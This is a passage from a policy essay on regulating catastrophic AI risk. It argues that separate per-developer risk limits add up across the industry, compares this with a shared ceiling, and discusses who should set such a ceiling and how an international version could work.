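Even if every company measured its risk perfectly against a fixed baseline, separate limits would not control the total risk. Suppose a regulator allows each of five developers to add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year in each of three areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Together, the 15 limits would allow a risk of 15 × 0.01% = 0.15% a year, or about 1 in 670. Over ten years, that is about 1.5%.

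The regulator could instead set one ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for the whole industry and divide it equally.

| Rule | Limit for each developer in each area | Total with five developers | Total with ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.15% a year | 0.30% a year |
| One shared ceiling | 1 in 150,000 a year, or 1 in 300,000 with ten developers | 0.01% a year | 0.01% a year |

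Under separate limits, each new developer brings its own allowance of risk. Under a ceiling, the existing developers have to make room for it.

The sum assumes that each developer's risk comes on top of the others'. If the same attackers would switch from one model to another, the true total is lower than the sum and depends mostly on the model with the weakest safeguards. A regulator would have to work out how much the risks overlap, which no developer can do from its own records.

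Risk can also rise simply because more people use a model. Suppose that a developer exactly meets its limit for biological attacks when 50 groups a year try to misuse its model. If its customer base doubles and the number of groups doubles too, the risk rises to 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. The model would still cross no new capability threshold, and the developer would still meet a rule that filters must stop 99.8% of attempts. Misuse may not grow in proportion to use, because determined attackers might have been among the first customers, but a company that looks only at capabilities would have no reason to find out. The AI Act includes the number of users among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

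A ceiling would have to be divided among developers. An equal split would favour small developers over large ones, while a split by number of users would protect the companies that are already biggest. Caputo and colleagues discuss a similar choice within a single company. Under a "risk budget", the company could choose any mix of safeguards that brought its risk down to a level society accepts, which would reward it for finding cheaper or more effective ones. Alternatively, a regulator could require particular safeguards at each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this might work better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

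The two approaches are compatible. A regulator could require every developer to protect model weights strongly against theft, without waiting for a risk estimate. It could then use a risk ceiling to decide when such requirements had become too weak for the number of models and users, which the requirements alone would not show.

### Who could set the ceiling

Developers have the technical knowledge to set a risk limit, but they also profit from a generous one. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public, rather than companies, should decide how much risk society accepts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, partly agrees, writing that determining acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits requires inclusive public discourse. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for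 intolerable risk.

Governments also have information that companies lack. A credible risk estimate has to combine what a developer knows about its model's capabilities and how people use it with what intelligence agencies know about who might want to carry out an attack.

A government could copy a numerical limit from another industry, as most regulators have done, but the number would depend largely on which industry it chose. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that British limits on the transport of dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A government could also look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, though drivers choose to take that risk and benefit from it themselves.

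The remaining method is to weigh the harms against the benefits. Maritime regulators did this using company revenue as the measure of benefit. They calculated how much revenue aviation earns for each death it risks, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it. Caputo and colleagues think the methods for comparing AI's benefits with its risks are not good enough yet, and would concentrate on the harms until the methods improve.

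A ceiling on the total risk would need an international agreement. The EU could set a ceiling for the models sold in Europe, but an attacker could use a model sold only elsewhere, and an attack planned in Europe could kill people in countries that had no say in the limit. Countries also differ in what they can withstand, so damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. The ministers at Seoul planned to identify shared thresholds but have not produced such an agreement.

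As a smaller first step, governments could require developers to report their risk estimates in the same units, with ranges and assumptions, and have a public body add them up, allowing for overlaps. The total would be very uncertain, and at first it might be useful only for showing which assumptions matter most. But it would be the first estimate of the combined risk from all developers, and a government needs some idea of that risk before it can decide whether it is too high.
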